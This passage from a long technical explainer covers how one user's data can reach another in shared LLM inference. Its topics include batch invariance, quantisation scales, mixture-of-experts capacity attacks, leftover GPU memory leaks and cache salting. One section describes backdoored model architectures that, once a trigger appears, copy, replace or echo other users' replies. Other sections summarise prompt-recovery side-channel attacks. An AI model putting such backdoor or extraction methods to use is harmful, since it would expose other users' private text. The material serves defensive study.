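The remedy is batch-invariant code, which adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies were identical. The company also timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with faster attention code took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

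Batch-invariant code is slower because it must use the same method for every batch size. A method that suits large batches leaves cores idle when the batch is small, and one that suits small batches does unnecessary additions when the batch is large.

SGLang added its own version the same month. In 50 trials of one prompt with varying batch sizes, ordinary SGLang gave three or four different replies, depending on the attention software, while the new mode gave the same reply every time. According to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the research organisation behind SGLang, the mode increased running time by 34% on average. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

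Later measurements on other systems showed larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran ten requests at once in SGLang and got 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931, because a bigger batch uses the GPU more efficiently. When the eleventh request required reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower code and the rate fell to about 415, so one customer's preference would more than halve everyone else's speed. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% in vLLM with much larger models.

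Both groups found more efficient ways to get the same result. They rely on most GPU routines computing the same output for a request at any position in the batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, and during decode it always computes a batch of the same size, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant code. It suits large jobs that keep the batch nearly full, because when only a few people are using the server, most of the computation is wasted on dummy tokens.

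Zhao and colleagues tested 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The replies were at most eight tokens long, compared with the 102 tokens for which Thinking Machines Lab's replies agreed, but comparing exact probabilities is a much stricter test than comparing words. The design does not hide timing, because prompts are processed one at a time and everyone queued behind a long prompt waits for it to finish.

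LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast code, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups before releasing them, and rolls back if any token differs. More than half of requests never needed a rollback. Only requests that need reproducible output are checked, so other requests in the batch keep most of their speed.

Batch-invariant inference systems are mainly useful for testing software and for comparing and training models. A provider that adopted one for privacy would incur substantial overhead to hide little more than the size of its batches. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still lists the feature as beta, and it is off by default.

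### One scale for the whole batch

Unlike rounding, dynamic quantisation can make a reply depend on the values in another request in the batch. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers less precisely, for example as one of 256 evenly spaced levels. In dynamic quantisation, the software chooses the spacing while the model runs, based on the smallest and largest numbers it has to store. If it uses the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch, one user's largest number sets the spacing for everyone.

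Suppose Alice's request has produced the numbers 0.50 and 1.23, and the largest number in Bob's request is 2.55. The 256 levels must cover the range from 0 to 2.55, so they are 0.01 apart, and the software can store both of Alice's numbers exactly. If Bob's largest number is 25.5 instead, the levels are 0.1 apart and Alice's 1.23 becomes 1.2. If it is 255, the levels are 1 apart and her 1.23 becomes 1. Neither Alice's input nor the batch size has changed. Using a separate scale for each request would stop Bob's numbers from affecting how Alice's are rounded.

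*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and found that 269 let data from one request affect the results of another. The files came from 519 collections and were all in ONNX, an open format that describes a model as a graph of operations. The paper traced the problem to a standard ONNX operation for dynamic quantisation that takes the smallest and largest numbers across the whole batch.

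The leak was unintentional, and Küchler and colleagues say it may be hard to exploit. Only a single scale passes between users. It is set by the most extreme numbers in the batch, and many different texts could produce the same one. The finding shows that one user's data can influence another's results in these files, but not that anyone could read a prompt this way. The files also don't show how common the problem is at large providers, which write much of their own serving software.

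### Proving that requests stay apart

Küchler and colleagues found these files with an information-flow check, which tracks each user's data through the model's graph before deployment. The check gives every request in the batch its own numbered label. When an operation combines values, the result receives all of their labels. If every part of each user's output carries only that user's label, no other request can have affected it, which proves noninterference for that graph.

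Storing every label for every number in a large model would take too much memory, so the check stores only the lowest and highest. A number depends on one user if its two labels are equal and on at least two users if they differ. For a batch of eight, the quantisation scale in the example would have labels 1 and 8. Every number stored with that scale would then have both labels, and the check would flag the model.

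Running a model on test inputs can miss a leak that those inputs don't trigger. The information-flow check doesn't depend on the values in a request, so its proof covers every possible prompt of a given size. The check took less than 30 minutes for even the most complicated models, and an operator has to run it only once per model.

The checker proved 361 of the 1,680 files safe and gave no verdict on 1,050 others. It can give a verdict only if the file fixes all its array sizes in advance and processes requests in batches, and if the checker has a rule for every operation the file uses. A proof holds only for the batch size and prompt length checked, so an operator has to repeat the check for each version in use. Küchler and colleagues leave out timing and assume that the software turning the graph into GPU instructions works correctly, so the check does not cover delays or rounding that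 changes with batch size.

### Models altered to steal

Küchler and colleagues designed the check mainly to catch sabotage. They showed that someone who can change a model's architecture (the operations it performs) can add a few operations that copy data from one request to another. The model behaves normally until a particular signal appears in a request. The attacker can then receive another user's reply or replace it with one of their own. Both attacks always work once the signal is present, because the altered model just moves data in memory.

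A third version made the altered model repeat the victim's prompt in its reply. In tests on three small open models, the best variants did this for 93% to 100% of prompts. Unaltered models did it for 5% to 8%, because an ordinary answer sometimes repeats the question.

These attacks require changing the architecture, which a customer who only sends requests can't do. The leak is direct rather than through a side channel, though here someone has planted the fault deliberately. Attackers also usually can't choose who shares their batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to other formats and republish them. The information-flow check would detect all three alterations, because each one puts a second user's label on an output.

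### Competing for experts

Requests in the same batch can compete directly in a mixture-of-experts model. At each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it uses about 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

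If many tokens go to the same expert, that expert is overloaded while others are idle, so some designs limit how many tokens each expert can take. With 96 tokens in a batch and two experts for each token, an even spread over eight experts gives 24 tokens each. The designer multiplies this by a slack factor, so a factor of 1.6 raises the limit to 38. Once an expert is full, further tokens must use another expert or pass to the next layer unchanged. Passing a token on unchanged makes the answer slightly worse.

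Suppose Alice and Bob have two tokens each, and the router's first choice for all four is the same expert, which has room for two. If the router handles Alice's tokens first, the expert has no room for Bob's. If Alice had written something that suited a different expert, Bob's tokens would have fit. Bob's result therefore depends on what Alice wrote.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) changed a model's answer to a target request by controlling the other seven requests in a batch of eight. The target request asked for the sum of 1 and 1. They gradually adjusted the other seven until these filled an expert that the target request needed, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

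The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, called the experiment a toy. Mixtral doesn't normally limit its experts, so they added a limit so tight that it would almost certainly have damaged longer answers. The model was unsure even before the attack, giving 2 a probability of 26% and 1 about 20%. The attacker also had to keep the neighbour last in the batch and see the probabilities in the neighbour's reply, which a real service wouldn't show to another customer. When they put the same seven requests beside two similar sums, one answer became wrong and the other didn't.

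The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half of the tokens in the batch. It also failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the requests or chose experts partly at random. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Only removing the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, or making it as large as the batch, guarantees that tokens never compete for room.

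### Reading a neighbour's message

Eight months later, the same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini showed that competition for experts could also reveal text. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. This gives every expert the same amount of work, but whether an expert takes a particular token depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

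Two identical tokens with identical text before them get the same score. If an expert has only one place left, their order in the batch decides which one gets it. An attacker can therefore create a tie by correctly guessing the text of another request in the batch, which makes the attacker's own output depend on the order. A wrong guess gets a different score, so the order makes no difference. The attacker can confirm the text one piece at a time, as in the Tenex password attack.

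In the experiment, the neighbour's secret message was one of the 1,000 most common English words. The attack recovered 996 of these words in full, and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters overall. It needed about 100 queries to the shared model for each character, plus many more to the attacker's private copy. Checking a guess at the complete message took two queries to the shared model.

Yona and colleagues tested the attack in a very restricted setting. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router with an expert-choice one, and rounded the router's numbers to make ties more likely. They also let the attacker choose from 27 characters, whereas Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of queries grows in proportion to the vocabulary, so trying every token in turn would take about 1,200 times as many. The attacker also needed a copy of the model, control over the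 order of the batch, and a neighbour whose message repeatedly appeared in the same batch as the attacker's.

Depth is an even bigger obstacle. The attacker has to work out which experts handled a token, and with eight experts in each of two layers there are 2^16, or 65,536, combinations. Each further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues said the attack was not feasible against real systems, although they expected better methods to make it more efficient and remove some of the assumptions. They recommended keeping different users' data independent within a batch, and suggested randomizing the batch order, the experts' capacity or the routing, which would disrupt an attack that depends on exact ties.

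An attacker can also exploit capacity limits by altering the model. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes tampered image-recognition models whose behaviour changes with batch size.

### How current models choose experts

Today, each token usually chooses its own experts, with no competition between users. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as standard. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that balances the work among its experts through training and, in its early layers, assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token itself. Neither method makes tokens from different users compete for places.

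Tests of vLLM's batch-invariant mode also suggest that the leading open models avoid the problem. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their output could hardly be the same in every batch if tokens competed for experts. Companies with closed models generally don't publish their routing, so outsiders can't rule out a capacity limit in those models.

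When each token's experts are selected without regard to the other tokens, a batch needs many experts at once. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. If the selections were independent, a batch of eight tokens would need about 57 experts and a batch of 32 about 163. The GPU has to read each one from memory, which takes up most of the decode time. The text in a batch can therefore still affect how long a step takes, even when it doesn't change the numerical results of other requests.

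Vankov and colleagues at Amazon propose saving time by choosing experts for the whole batch. The engine adds up each expert's scores across all the tokens, keeps the experts with the highest totals, and routes each token to its highest-scoring experts among those. Every token keeps at least its top-scoring expert. This reduced the number of experts in use by up to 30% and raised speed by up to 14%, while accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

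Choosing experts by their total scores across a batch makes the experts a token uses depend on the other requests in the batch. Suppose Alice's token has scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for experts A, B and C, and would normally use A and B. Bob's token, in the same batch, has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, so an engine with room for two experts keeps A and C, and Alice's token has to use C instead of B. If Bob's scores for B and C were swapped, the engine would keep A and B. Nobody has shown that an attacker could read text through such a system, but an information-flow check should flag it, because the totals combine scores from every user in the batch.

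## Memory left behind by other users' requests

Memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them, so a program that reads memory before writing to it can find what an earlier program left there. Operating systems normally clear ordinary memory before giving it to a different program. GPUs and the software that runs on them have not always done this, partly because clearing takes time.

When data left in memory by one user's request reaches another user, it is a direct leak rather than a side channel. Some of these leaks have exposed real customers' text, whereas the researchers who demonstrated cache attacks on live services used text they had sent themselves.

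### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw involves local memory, a small, fast working area on the GPU chip that is separate from the much larger main memory holding a model's weights and KV cache. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory between programs, so a second program on the same GPU could read what the first had left there, even though their main memory was separate.

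Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaif, who found the flaw, tested it on an AMD desktop graphics card running a 7-billion-parameter model. Each GPU operation exposed about 5.5 megabytes, for a total of about 181 megabytes per question, which was enough to reconstruct the model's reply with few errors. The numbers from which the model chooses each token pass through local memory, and anyone with a copy of the same open model can convert them back into words.

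The attacker needed to run a program on the victim's GPU. On a phone or laptop, that program could be an ordinary app. Trail of Bits found no leak in the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm GPUs it tested. Most large model services run on NVIDIA's chips, so LeftoverLocals mainly threatened people who ran models on their own devices. Researchers had reported similar leaks in NVIDIA GPUs years earlier, which may be why Trail of Bits found none in the newer ones.

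Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked when Trail of Bits published its findings. Imagination had updated its driver software the month before, and Qualcomm supplied new firmware for some devices. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running side by side, but administrators had to switch it on.

### The Workers AI leak

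In 2026, a similar failure to clear memory exposed customers of Workers AI, Cloudflare's commercial service for running open models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (26 October 2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's account at length, reports that 155 replies sent between 27 August and 9 September contained data from requests that other customers had sent to the same model shortly before. All 155 were replies to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words.

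Cloudflare advertised GLM-5.3 with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, the most text the model can handle at once. It ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, which Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* says uses each GPU more efficiently. The prefill group computes the KV cache for a prompt and sends it over the network to the decode group, which generates the reply. But the prefill GPUs had room for a cache of only 681,280 tokens, 65% of the advertised window.

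Cloudflare's engineers knew about the mismatch before launch. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, they assumed that SGLang would reject overlong prompts with an error. Customers with very long prompts could then have complained, but no data would have leaked.

SGLang rejected these prompts, but internally it replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. A later step checked only whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on to decode. Suppose a prompt needed ten pages, the fixed-size units of memory the engine allocates. Prefill wrote the placeholder's key and value numbers to one page, but decode read all ten. The other nine could still hold key and value numbers from earlier requests, because the engine keeps a page's contents after a request ends until a later request overwrites them.

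The model then continued from those leftover keys and values as if they came from the customer's own prompt. The customer received a fluent reply with a success code and no sign of an error. Storing keys and values instead of text therefore gives little protection if the engine feeds the model the wrong ones, because the model can turn them back into text.

Clearing the pages would have produced a nonsensical reply instead of this leak, and would have added little time for a long prompt. In the example from *SMetric*, a KV cache of 128,000 tokens takes up about 32 gigabytes. An H100 can write to its memory at about 3 terabytes a second, so clearing that much would take about 10 milliseconds. Anthropic reported 11.5 seconds for processing a somewhat shorter prompt without a cache. This estimate of the clearing time excludes the delay to other requests that need the memory at the same moment,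 which matters more on a busy server with many short prompts.

Before launch, Cloudflare tested status codes and whether replies streamed properly, but not whether the answers were correct. One very long prompt with a known answer might have exposed the fault.

Someone who noticed the fault could have exploited it. A long enough prompt costs about 95 cents at Cloudflare's listed price of $1.40 per million new input tokens. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done this, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents. An attacker also could not have chosen whose data came back. A cache attack, by contrast, can test a specific guess about someone's text but reveals very little at a time.

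### Reporting and repairing the fault

Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, more than seven weeks before Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3. The report described garbage in the output but did not identify a leak. Such leaks are easy to miss because a language model's strange reply might come from a software fault, somebody else's data or the model itself.

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic recognised the leak on Workers AI and reported it to Cloudflare late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC. It restored the model at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill memory now has room for about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and SGLang rejects an over-long prompt before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare now also compares the memory size with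 the context window before deploying a model.

Cloudflare's public status page that day described the problem as "increased errors" and did not mention other customers' data. Cloudflare published its full account 47 days later, on the same day as the SGLang team. It had good reason to delay the technical details, because other companies were running the same software and the release that Cloudflare recommends they install came out only on 19 October. This reason did not rule out privately warning customers whose text might have leaked, and Cloudflare did not disclose in its account whether it had done so.

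The SGLang team found a wider group of related faults, which Cornelißen describes from the team's report. If a request stops early, one machine may release the request's memory while another is still sending data to it. The late data can then overwrite part of the KV cache of whichever request uses that memory next. The team called this a "distributed use-after-free", after the single-machine bug known as "use after free". Default settings had allowed it since early 2025, but only in systems that split prefill from decode and used one of three software libraries to move the cache.

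Version 0.5.21 protected users of two of the libraries by default, and version 0.5.22 added the third. Some remaining fixes came in 0.5.23. Older release lines received none of these fixes, so operators had to upgrade. SGLang can also detect a cache that changed in transit by having the decode machine compare a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. This check is off by default because of its overhead, and it doesn't yet work for every kind of model.

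Operators still need to check the configuration after an upgrade. Changing the model's weights, their precision or how the model is spread over GPUs changes the memory left for the KV cache, so a context window that used to fit may no longer fit.

LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (4 December 2026) announces a rule that fits the lesson of the incident, although it presents the rule as a general compatibility promise. Earlier versions sometimes changed or ignored an unsupported setting and continued with a warning. In the cases addressed so far, the new version refuses to start or rejects the request, and the developers will treat any remaining silent change as a bug. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so one mistake in it can affect the customers of many providers.

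Leftover data is a problem outside AI too. On 24 September, Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' programs, that could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. Researchers at another company, Accomplish, had found the flaw.

Other suspected leaks remain unconfirmed. In mid-2026 some users of Anthropic's API said they had received replies about strangers' tasks, while the company was reporting "elevated errors" on several Claude models. The security vendor cside collected these reports but noted that Anthropic had not confirmed any exposure between users. Models can generate convincing details of a task that nobody submitted, so an odd reply is weak evidence unless somebody recognises their own text in it or the provider can reproduce the fault.

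### What confidential computing protects

Some customers don't want to rely on a provider's good conduct or on the security of its whole network. Confidential computing uses special features of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips to keep a program's memory closed to the owner of the machine and to other software running there. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how providers use it to run language models. The user's prompt travels encrypted to the protected machine, and only the code inside can read it.

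The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code. The user's software can check this certificate before sending a prompt, and an auditor can compare the certificate with a fingerprint of the published source code. If that code doesn't store prompts, the certificate is evidence that the provider keeps its promise not to store them. Small providers such as Phala and NEAR AI built their businesses on this, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

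But an attestation only shows which code is running, so it can't rule out mistakes in that code. The faulty version of SGLang could have run inside a protected machine with a valid certificate. It would still have read uncleared pages, because the engine has to be able to read its own memory.

An attacker can also take over the protected code, as NEAR AI learned in November 2026. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on one of its model servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those customers had sent in confidential mode. Miller traces the break-in to an administrative function of SGLang for which NEAR AI had set no password, and to a mistake in NEAR AI's own software that let an outsider reach that function.

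The intruder got into other systems from that server and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents running outside the confidential environment. An outside company, teemoon, had warned in August that the administrative functions lacked a password, but its reviews missed the two flaws that let the attacker exploit this. Outsiders can check published code for mistakes but may still miss them. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, a reseller of private inference. The weakness could have let Venice's own servers read the answers.

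Confidential computing does not by itself remove timing differences between users. Memory encryption stops an outsider from reading the KV cache directly, but cache hits are still faster than misses, and another tenant can time them through the normal interface. Packet sizes also remain visible to anyone watching the network, unless the provider pads them.

An attestation could still help customers find out whether they share a cache with strangers, which Gu and colleagues had to infer from providers' response times. If a provider published code that gives each customer a separate cache, the attestation could show that this code was handling the requests. It would also have to cover the configuration, since the same software can share or separate caches depending on how the operator sets it up.

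### Thefts from live services

The best evidence of how prompts leak comes from a study by the security researcher HD Moore. He planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for attempts to use the secrets. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to know them, so any attempt to use one showed that somebody had read a prompt they shouldn't have, through a breach or misuse.

Miller reports that the relay service OpenRouter disconnected three providers after the study, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Together they handled at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, or up to 125 billion tokens. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, which stopped after 11 November.

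Phala sold only confidential inference, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. Miller concludes that the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. That is plausible for a theft through a dashboard, but an intruder could have seen the requests of NEAR AI's customers even though they had confidential mode switched on.

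Moore's method can detect a thief who reads whole prompts, but it would almost never detect a side-channel attack. A fake access key of 20 random characters, each with 64 possible values, contains 120 bits of information, and Sun, Cai and colleagues recovered only 16 bits from a shared cache on a live route. Someone guessing through a cache would therefore be very unlikely to obtain a planted key, even if they could confirm easier things about other people's prompts. Moore's study also misses any thief who reads prompts without trying the secrets in them, so it probably undercounts breaches.

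No published case appears to document a criminal theft from a live model service through a side channel. The closest example outside AI is a demonstration against Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs many customers' code within a single process. According to eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*, researchers extracted a token of the kind websites use to recognise logged-in users. They used Spectre, a weakness in processors that start work before knowing whether they will need it. The processor discards the unneeded result, but traces that an attacker can measure remain in its cache. The attack worked even though Cloudflare had already restricted the precise clocks and other features that make such measurements easier.

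The lack of known thefts is only modest evidence that side channels are harmless in practice, because someone can test whether a document is in a cache with requests that look like any others, and the victim notices nothing. Evron could report the Workers AI leak because the evidence was in the replies, and Moore could detect thieves because they used what they stole. But an intruder in a provider's logs gets complete prompts from many customers at once, so a thief who wants credentials or bulk data has little reason to probe a cache. Someone who already suspects a particular text, such as a rival bidder or a colleague with an account at the same company, does have a reason to try. Piecewise guessing takes hundreds or thousands of similar requests. A provider could search its records for these, but none seems to have published the results of such a search.

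## Separating users' caches and sharing only some text

Operators don't need to detect cache probing if strangers never share a cache. Until April 2025, vLLM had no simple way to keep different groups' caches separate while still reusing prompts within each group. Its developers added one that month, and in May they published a security advisory about the timing leak, CVE-2025-46570.

*Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, an entry in the public OSV database of software flaws, describes the tests behind the advisory. The testers ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 GPU and compared the time to first token for cache hits and misses. They reported that the chance of a randomly chosen hit looking faster than a randomly chosen miss was 0.571 when one token matched and 0.99 when eight did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect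 separation. If hit and miss times follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to advantages of about 0.10 and 0.90.

The advisory says that an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses with one token, which overstates a result so close to guessing. The testers had also reduced vLLM's blocks from 16 tokens to two. vLLM stores only full blocks, so a one-token match should not have been a hit. With the normal 16-token blocks, even an eight-token match would reveal nothing. The test shows that a small time saving is detectable, but it makes recovering unknown text look easier than it is.

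The flaw has a severity score of 2.6 out of 10, a low score. In the official record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the score reflects that the attacker needs only an ordinary account and a network connection, but that the attack is difficult, depends on another user's action (presumably sending a prompt) and exposes little confidential information. Rating the loss of confidentiality as high, which would suit a server that handles many medical questions, would raise the score to 4.8, a medium score.

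OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the problem as patched in vLLM 0.9.0, but the patch only adds an option. An operator who upgrades and changes nothing else still runs one cache for all users, and a security scanner that compares version numbers will report the server as fixed.

### A salt in the first key

The option is a salt, which a contributor with the username dr75 proposed in early April 2025 in *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*. vLLM's maintainers accepted the code on 30 April. The salt works because vLLM computes each block's fingerprint, or key, partly from the previous block's key.

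Suppose Alice and Bob send the same 40-token prompt. It fills two blocks of 16 tokens, and vLLM doesn't store the remaining eight. Without salts, both prompts produce the same two keys, so Bob's request reuses the blocks from Alice's. If their requests carry different salts, vLLM mixes each salt into the first key, so the first keys differ. The second keys also differ because each depends on the first. vLLM finds nothing under Bob's keys and processes his whole prompt, as it would if Alice had never sent hers. The salt never reaches the model, so it doesn't affect the reply.

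A reviewer asked why the code didn't add the salt to every block, and dr75 (2025) replied that the chain of keys already carried it to all of them. Another reviewer wondered whether salts would help much, since vLLM already started its keys from a random number that changed with each launch. But everyone using a running server shares that number, so it doesn't separate their caches. The reviewer dropped the objection after reading about the attack.

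Anyone who sends the same salt shares the same cache. If users choose their own salts, a company's name would be a poor choice because it is easy to guess, and dr75 proposed random strings of 256 bits. Separation also fails if two different inputs produce the same key. vLLM's current documentation, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, warns that a faster but weaker method of computing keys makes this slightly more likely and could leak private information. vLLM has used the stronger SHA-256 by default since version 0.11.

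Salts are still optional. A chang-l (2025) submission to TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, added the same kind of salt that August, also with none by default. vLLM had two engines at the time, and dr75 noticed during the review that the older one would have accepted a salt and ignored it. The final code returned an error instead, so that users wouldn't rely on protection they didn't have.

### What separation costs

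According to vLLM's documentation, salts protect users "without compromising performance". This is true of the calculation, which adds one value to one key, but users with different salts also lose the chance to reuse each other's text. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how much reuse there was to lose in three public collections of prompts:

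| Collection | Reuse within one user's requests | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Separate caches lose everything in the last column. The figures vary so widely that they reflect the collections more than real services. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *CachePrune* that public datasets don't divide prompts by user accurately enough to test reuse within a user. The production traces from Alibaba, where hits between users were rare, are better evidence for ordinary chat and business traffic.

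The delay also depends on the model. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches raised the time to first token by 2.3–8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 8.3–38.9% for the 70-billion version. In a test with long conversations, the increase was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. A larger model takes longer to process a prompt, so each lost cache hit adds more delay.

Separate caches also fill memory with copies of the same instructions. At the rate given in *SMetric*, 8,000 tokens of instructions take up about 2 gigabytes. If 500 people use the same application with separate caches, the server needs about 1,000 gigabytes to keep those instructions cached for everyone, compared with about 2 gigabytes for one shared copy.

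### Many people behind one account

Most providers now separate caches by organisation, account or workspace, but the audits of relays found strangers sharing a cache through a reseller's account. An account can also be too broad a boundary within one organisation. For example, a law firm may have to keep teams acting for different clients apart, even though they all use the firm's account.

Sun and Xiao argue that whoever knows the real boundary between users, such as the reseller or the application's developer, should send an isolation key with each request, and that the engine should use it as a salt. Each layer in between has to pass the key on. They cite a case in which storage shared by several machines left the salt out of its cache keys, so an observer could again detect other users' cache hits.

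Narrower boundaries also require more computation. If 20 people at a company ask about the same 30,000-token contract, a company-wide salt lets the server process it once. With a salt for each person, the server processes it 20 times, for a total of 600,000 tokens. If each request can carry only one salt, the company must therefore choose between sharing the cached contract and hiding people's questions from their colleagues.

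dr75 also proposed a design that avoids this choice by giving different messages in a prompt different salts. The instructions at the start would have none, so that everybody could share them. The contract would have the company's salt and the question would have the user's own. An employee could then reuse the contract without being able to test what a colleague had asked. dr75 preferred this design in the long run but considered it harder to build, because the engine has to track where each message begins after it has turned the prompt into tokens. vLLM's current documentation describes only one salt per request.

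The simplest compromise is to share only the fixed instructions and keep the rest of each user's cache private. This may be enough for agents, since it would keep roughly 85% of the reuse in the *SMetric* traces, and no software would have to judge what is private. Other people could still learn that somebody was using a particular application, and could try to guess its instructions if the developer kept them secret.

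### Checking text before sharing it

Chu and colleagues wanted to share more than the instructions. Their system, SafeKV, extends SGLang and first keeps every block private to the user who sent it. Up to three checks then run in the background. The first looks for fixed patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. The second runs the text through a small language model with about a billion parameters. If the result is uncertain, the third uses the main model, with the recent conversation as context. SafeKV marks a block as shareable if the checks find nothing sensitive. Replies don't wait for the checks, so a slow check only delays reuse by other users.

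The first check alone classified 37–39% of test prompts correctly in four languages, and the small model classified about 97% correctly. On longer prompts where the context mattered, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90%. But fewer than 8% of requests reach the third check, and those that the small model confidently misclassifies never do. Chu and colleagues had first tried models trained specifically to find personal data. One with a reported accuracy of 99.4% found only a third of the examples in tests on 16 kinds of data it hadn't been trained to recognise.

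SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a server with separate caches. In long conversations, its time to first token was 26% shorter than with separate caches for Qwen3-235B and 38% shorter for DeepSeek-R1. Compared with full sharing, it was 12% longer for Qwen3-235B and 34% longer for DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV made little difference for short, unrelated questions. When users shared about 8,000 tokens of instructions, it was slightly slower than sharing only those instructions.

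A rival team, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), got less favourable results in *CacheSolidarity*. They rebuilt SafeKV on vLLM because its code was not public. In their main test, the small model took 2.6 seconds on average, whereas Chu and colleagues had measured less than 125 milliseconds. It shared a GPU with the main model and had to write out a structured report. Blocks often left memory before the checks had cleared them, and with a 13-billion-parameter model SafeKV had fewer hits than separate caches did. It did better than separate caches with a 70-billion-parameter model, when the small model had its own GPU. SafeKV's benefit therefore depends on spare hardware as well as on the traffic.

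Chu and colleagues report that attackers failed to tell hits from misses more than 94% of the time. A further safeguard makes a block private again when its pattern of use looks like probing. The paper describes the trigger inconsistently, in one place as an unusually wide spread of users and in another as many hits from few users. Either way, the safeguard acts only after someone has reused the block, and that reuse may be enough for an observer to confirm a text they already have.

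SafeKV does not hide cache hits on text that it classifies as harmless. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, it missed about 3% of prompts with secrets, including "I work in the only bakery in the city", which identifies the writer without naming anyone. Its categories also mostly cover personal data. Operators can add keywords such as project codes, but a rival's bid or an unpublished plan may contain none of them.

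### Sharing around the private words

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had built the PromptPeek attack, developed CachePrune to share more of the text around private details. In a public collection of questions with retrieved web passages, the user's own words made up 8.8% of each prompt. A detector marked 2.3% of those words as sensitive, or about 0.2% of the whole prompt. Ordinary prompt caching can't skip over the sensitive words, because a match must run unbroken from the first token. If a patient's name comes before a 2,000-token medical leaflet, sharing the leaflet's cached numbers would let another user confirm a guess at the name.

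CachePrune cuts the prompt at each sensitive word and stores the pieces of text between those words separately. A later prompt can reuse any piece of at least 128 tokens, wherever it appears in that prompt. In the example, the next patient's request could reuse the leaflet without matching the first patient's name.

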